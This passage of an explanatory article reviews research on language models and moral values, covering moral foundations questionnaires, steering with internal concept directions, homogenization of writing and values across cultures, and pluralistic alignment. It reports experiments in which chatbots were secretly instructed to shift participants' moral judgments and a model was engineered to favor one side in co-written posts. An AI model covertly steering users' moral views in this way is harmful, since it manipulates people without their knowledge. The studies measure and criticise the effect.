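Abdurahman and colleagues used two comparisons to argue that GPT does not reproduce the human nomological network. They calculated the correlation between each pair of foundations across the 3,902 people and across the 1,000 runs of GPT-3.5. They also drew networks of partial correlations, which measure how closely two foundations are related after controlling for the other four.

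Both comparisons have a more serious problem than the pooled human benchmark, which is that people differ from one another in lasting ways and runs of an identical prompt do not. Foundations correlate across people because of these lasting differences. Someone with a traditional upbringing, for example, may score high on both authority and purity. If GPT-3.5 answered the items separately, the true correlation between any two foundations would be zero. If it answered them together, the correlations would reflect how earlier answers influenced later ones. Neither result would show whether the model had learned how moral values go together in people.

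A better test would use respondents that really differ, such as personas or separate models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compares 50 models across a range of questionnaires. The researchers sent each item in a separate request at a temperature of 1, and they note that random variation in the answers tends to weaken the correlations between items.

### Moral foundations inside the model

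Researchers can also avoid the problem by examining a model's internal activity instead of its answers. Yu and colleagues, including Abdurahman, did this with seven pairs of openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each pair consisted of one version from before post-training and one from after.

Each layer of a model represents the text it reads as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. Yu and colleagues fed the models about 200 short scenarios for each of five foundations, keeping fairness as a single category, plus a set about breaches of mere social convention. GPT-5 mini wrote many of the scenarios, and people checked them. For care, the team averaged the points for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for the contrasting ones. The result is an arrow, or concept direction, that points from other content toward care. They repeated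 this for every foundation and layer.

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled for moral content, giving the models only the text. For each foundation, they checked whether posts about it lay farther along its direction than the comparison posts did. This held for all five foundations in each of the seven models without post-training, so the distinctions must come from pretraining.

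However, "separable" is a modest claim here. The team reports that a post about the right foundation would outscore a comparison post more than 55 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent, so in the weakest cases the two sets of scores may have overlapped almost completely. It also used the layer where each separation was largest, which favors a positive result.

The effect of post-training varied by model. It made care easier to separate in Llama-3.1-8B and sanctity in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B it made all five foundations harder to separate, and in Llama-3.1-70B it changed little. Because the measure concerns only how distinctly a model represents care, the Llama-3.1-8B result doesn't support the suspicion that post-training makes models overvalue it.

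To test whether the directions affect behavior, Yu and colleagues used steering, which means adding a multiple of each direction to a model's internal activity while it answered the MFQ-2. Adding the loyalty direction should raise the loyalty score, and subtracting it should lower the score. Scores changed as expected, and roughly linearly, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering also shifted answers about political ideology and other values in ways that moral psychologists would expect. These results are stronger than the Reddit ones because they show that the models use the directions when they answer.

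The steering results are compatible with the low variance in the 2024 paper. A model can distinguish purity from loyalty internally and still give every purity statement the same low rating on every run. It can also tell five foundations apart without giving them equal weight, or the weight that any particular population gives them.

The evidence for cultural coverage is weaker still. The team chose the five categories in advance, so they could not have discovered a moral concern that the theory leaves out. The scenarios and Reddit posts were in English, and a direction that separates English examples of purity may miss what purity means to a devout Hindu or Muslim. The directions may also partly reflect subject matter, since scenarios about loyalty often involve teams and countries, while those about care involve injuries. Yu and colleagues think their results support the view that morality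 has several distinct parts and does not reduce to harm, but that depends on how far the directions represent moral concerns and not just these topics.

Steering could vary a model's answers without a high temperature. But applying a single steering strength moves every answer in the same direction, so it changes the average without creating disagreement. To imitate 19 populations, a researcher would have to choose many different strengths for each foundation and combine them in realistic proportions, which would have to come from surveys of people.

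## Whether use makes people's values more alike, and what designers could do

In an opinion article for *Policy Insights from the Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Yalda Daryani, Zhivar Sourati and Morteza Dehghani warn that chatbots could make whole cultures more alike. Abdurahman, whose own 2024 warning was about research, is not an author of the article, though he did his doctoral work in the USC laboratory that Dehghani heads. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) had already argued this at greater length in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, which cites Abdurahman's 2024 paper as evidence that models reflect WEIRD assumptions.

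The argument is that models give similar answers to everyone, and because a great many people rely on them to write and make decisions, the users' own language and judgments move toward the models' answers. In the last step of the argument, the text those users produce helps train the next models, which become narrower still. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* (2026), the university's account of the article, quotes Dehghani as saying that "the cycle reinforces itself."

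A little algebra shows what the chain requires. Let x be a person's rating of some moral statement, m the answer a model gives that person, and a the fraction of the gap between them that the person closes after reading it:

x′ = (1 − a)x + a·m

If everyone receives the same m and a is 0.1, one exchange shrinks the standard deviation of people's ratings by 10 percent. Ten exchanges with permanent effects would shrink it to about 35 percent of its original size. If each effect fades before the next exchange, the reductions don't accumulate. And if an agreeable chatbot tells each user roughly what that user already thinks, m is close to x and people's ratings don't converge. So use makes people's values more alike over time only if the answers are similar across users and change people's minds lastingly.

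### One model in many languages

A model that keeps giving the same answer in English might answer differently in Arabic or Swedish, so people around the world might not all get the same answer. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) tested this in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, a study from the IMT School for Advanced Studies in Lucca, Italy, and the University of Florence. They took 13 questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study that ask whether acts such as cheating on taxes, abortion or suicide can be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They put each question to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten times in every language the surveys had used. They then averaged the answers for each country, weighting each language by its share of that country's questionnaires.

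The model's answers varied by language, but not in the same way that populations differ. The answers matched survey results best for English-speaking and Western European countries. WEIRD and other countries also looked closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

The pattern depended on the subject. The model condemned tax cheating, bribery and fare dodging in nearly every language, and more harshly than people do. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around the values typical of WEIRD countries. On political violence, its answers varied more than people's do.

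The paper contradicts itself about the direction of the shift on the personal and bioethical questions. One passage describes the model as more restrictive than people outside the WEIRD countries, but the paper's discussion implies that it is more permissive. The model should be more permissive if its answers cluster around the values of people in WEIRD countries, who accept these behaviors more.

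Some of the compression also comes from using languages to stand for countries. Every country surveyed only in Spanish gets the same model scores, and 86 percent of Kenya's score comes from the English answers that also represent Britain and Australia. A Kenyan who writes to a chatbot in English may receive those answers, but we can infer little from the result about how the model would respond if it were told the user was Kenyan.

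### Similar prose and similar values

The easiest part of the chain to believe is that people rely on language models. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and over 150 million for Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. Those totals don't measure how many people ask about right and wrong, or how many use a model only to fix code.

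The best evidence on culture and writing comes from Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online and had each write four short pieces in English: one each on a favorite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned 65 participants to receive suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The suggestions cut the average time per task by 35 percent for Indians and 30 percent for Americans, and the model supplied about half the text of the Indians' essays.

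The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them, on a scale where 1 means practically the same content. With suggestions, Indians' writing moved closer to Americans' unaided writing than Americans' writing moved toward Indians'. A simple program that guessed the writer's country from the essay was right 90.6 percent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 percent with them. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55 percent of the time on those emails.

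The model's first suggestions were pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for the festival. Indians who wrote about Diwali without help described details such as worshipping the goddess Laxmi. Those who wrote with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

These effects are plausible, but the statistics make them look more certain than they are. The main test treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although they come from only 118 people and each essay appears in many pairs.

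The essays became more alike partly because the same model wrote much of them. The experiment did not test whether participants kept writing that way without the model, and it did not show that their preferences had changed. Almost the same proportion of Indians wrote about Christmas with suggestions (five of 36) as without (three of 24). After the writing tasks, participants also filled in a short questionnaire on ten basic values, and Indians and Americans differed significantly on eight. Agarwal and colleagues used it to confirm that the two groups were culturally different. They did not compare the answers of people who had and had not used the suggestions, which would have been a first test of whether the suggestions changed anyone's values, though one short session would probably change little.

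Another experiment, which Sourati and colleagues describe, tested opinions more directly. Maurice Jakesch and others had people write social media posts with a model they had engineered to favor one side, and the writers' answers to a later survey shifted toward that side. Writing with a model that favors a position can therefore influence people's attitudes, at least briefly.

### Moral advice and how long it lasts

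Chatbots can also change moral judgments directly. In May 2023, for *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave people the trolley problem about pushing a stranger off a bridge. Each participant first read a real answer that ChatGPT had given to a similar question in December 2022. The answers either favored or opposed sacrificing one person. The analysis covered 1,269 people who correctly remembered what the advice was and who had given it.

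Among participants who read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice, 70 percent thought it right to push the stranger, compared with 27 percent of those who read its argument against. The results did not differ significantly when participants saw only the recommendation (77 and 23 percent) or when the advice was attributed to a human "moral advisor". Krügel and colleagues think people welcome almost any advice that gets them out of a dilemma.

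Advice can change the average judgment a lot without making people's judgments more alike. In the group that ChatGPT advised to push, two randomly chosen people would disagree about 42 percent of the time, compared with about 39 percent in the group it advised not to. There was no group without advice, so we can't tell from the experiment whether either recommendation made people more alike. If half the population received each recommendation, disagreement would rise to about 50 percent. ChatGPT's advice in 2022 varied with the wording of the question. By the time the paper appeared, ChatGPT identified the dilemma and no longer recommended either option.

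Teng and colleagues tested whether such changes last. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 people with an average age of 23 rated how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. Each then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral argument. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency on acts the participant had rated above 5 and for strictness on those rated below 5.

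The lenient arguments lowered the average rating from 7.48 to 6.98, and it was 6.81 about two weeks later, when 47 people returned. The strict arguments, which only 26 of those people received, raised the average from 3.19 to 4.44, and it was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings of the other acts hardly changed. The abstract describes the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the immediate and later ratings were not statistically significant, so the evidence that the effect lasted is stronger than the evidence that it grew.

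People did move toward the middle, but only because the researchers had told the chatbot to push them there. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out another explanation, which is that high and low ratings tend to drift toward the average when people rate something again. Even so, a chatbot told to persuade people is a poor guide to what happens when someone asks an ordinary chatbot for help with a letter.

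Two weeks is also short compared with the years a culture takes to change. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge a lack of studies that follow people's thinking over time. Such studies would need a comparison group, because some scholars think Western ways of thinking were already spreading before chatbots existed. If young people in Jakarta and Toronto gave more similar answers to the MFQ-2 in 2035 than they do today, films, schools and migration might explain the change as well as chatbots do.

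### From users back to models

Models could also become narrower even if no user changed their mind. Sourati and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, because human annotation is expensive. They cite experiments in which a model's output became less varied after such training.

When people use models to rewrite their text and later models train on it, the text may mostly pass on a plainer style. Sourati's team studied more than 880,000 texts. According to the abstract reposted by The Living Library, rewriting by models reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21 to 50 percent while keeping the core content. An essay defending arranged marriage would still defend it after a model had polished the grammar. Training on many such essays could make later models' prose more uniform without making their values more Western. Developers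 can select their training data and change their post-training, so they could weaken or strengthen this feedback loop.

### Three forms of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people with different values. In 2024, the computer scientist Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it. Each would lead a system to give a different answer to a question such as "Should I take in my aging father or find him a nursing home?"

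- Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable answers in one response. The model might explain the case for a child's duty to a parent, the case for following the father's wishes and medical needs, and the case for protecting the caregiver's own life. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism adopts a viewpoint on request. If the user asks for a Confucian answer, the model should give one that Confucians would recognize as theirs.
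- Distributional pluralism matches the spread of opinion in a population. If 70 percent of people in a country would take the father in, the model should recommend it in about 70 percent of runs.

Abdurahman's findings bear differently on each of these forms, which he did not propose as remedies. The low variance of GPT-3.5's MFQ-2 scores and the distance between its average answers and those of less WEIRD populations are both failures of distributional pluralism. They matter to a researcher who wants simulated survey participants. They matter less to the person with the aging father, who would gain nothing from a model that picked its advice at random in proportion to how common each view is nationally.

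An Overton answer would probably serve that person better, but Abdurahman's questionnaires could not test for one because they required a single number. A model that rates every loyalty statement 2 might still explain the case for loyalty well in a paragraph. His review of attempts to make ChatGPT answer as a member of some group concerns steerable pluralism, as does the later work on steering models from the inside. Raising a model's loyalty score shows that its answers can be changed, but a Confucian might still reject the result.

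Steering also requires the user to supply a viewpoint. In the writing experiment, GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text gave it Indian context, but participants had nowhere else to tell it who they were. For Indian participants, the first celebrity it suggested was never the one they finally chose. A model that always adopted the user's viewpoint would preserve differences between people, but partly by never challenging anyone.

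### Whether a less WEIRD model is better

A more representative model would reproduce some cruel opinions. In the World Values Survey, 91 percent of New Zealanders said a man is "never" justified in beating his wife, compared with 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. GPT-3.5 also answered "never", and few people would want a chatbot to give a less Western answer.

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* tested whether this is a general problem. The researchers took five models' answers to the survey and had three models judge whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two judges agreed. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that violated at least one article.

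| Model | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian | Arab | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The paper concludes that less WEIRD models such as BLOOM and Qwen were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights. This figure is their gap from GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration, in percentage points. The comparison with GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, is much less clear. Qwen's violation rate under the Declaration was practically the same as GPT-3.5's, and BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. GPT-4 may have done well because of its abilities or post-training rather than because it was WEIRD.

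The measurement is also rough. The judges were right on about 91 percent of the 150 answers that the researchers checked by hand, and the 9 percent error rate is larger than any gap between the models under the Declaration. The judges also flagged some answers that described an abuse without approving of it, such as one saying that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running for office.

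The objection still holds despite these problems, because it requires only one case in which a common opinion is a bad one, and the question about wife-beating is such a case. How much it matters depends on what the model is for. A simulation of Tajik survey respondents should reproduce their answers, while a chatbot advising a Tajik woman should not tell her that her husband may be justified in beating her. Human rights could set the limits of an Overton answer, which could still include differing views on nursing homes or loyalty to relatives. People would still dispute where those limits lie. For example, the two researchers who checked the judges' work disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbors violates anyone's rights.

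The paper suggests combining representation with rights through Constitutional AI, in which developers train a model to follow a written set of principles, with public feedback on what the principles should be. It presents this as only a partial solution. Written principles make a developer's choices easier to inspect, but someone still has to choose the principles and decide what happens when they conflict.

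### Proposed changes to training

Daryani, Sourati and Dehghani propose changes at three points in development. According to USC Dornsife, they want pretraining data to include more material from different languages, regions and cultural traditions. In post-training, they want developers to use culturally varied examples and consult psychologists, anthropologists, linguists and policymakers who work with the communities concerned. They also want to change how evaluators judge answers. They argue that companies already hire evaluators from many countries but train them to apply the same Western standards.

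Training models on more varied data is a reasonable start. BLOOM, whose training text covered 46 languages, was the least WEIRD of the five models in the human rights study. But judging by the Lucca results, a model can work in dozens of languages and still give answers that fit Western countries best, so adding languages probably won't be enough.

The proposal on evaluators addresses a problem that more data might not fix. Suppose half of a company's evaluators prefer an answer that stresses duty to the father and half prefer one that stresses the caregiver's freedom. If the company averages their scores, training may favor a bland compromise that neither half wanted, even if the evaluators are diverse. The group recommends judging answers by several standards, but this would help only if the company kept those judgments separate and used them to train a model that can give more than one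 good answer.

Product changes might also help. Sourati and colleagues suggest testing whether people keep more of their own ideas when they think before consulting a model, or when they can see how it has changed their text. For example, a writing assistant could wait until an Indian user had named a festival before offering to finish the sentence. Adding this delay would be cheaper than retraining a model, and a company could test it by repeating the essay experiment with the delay.
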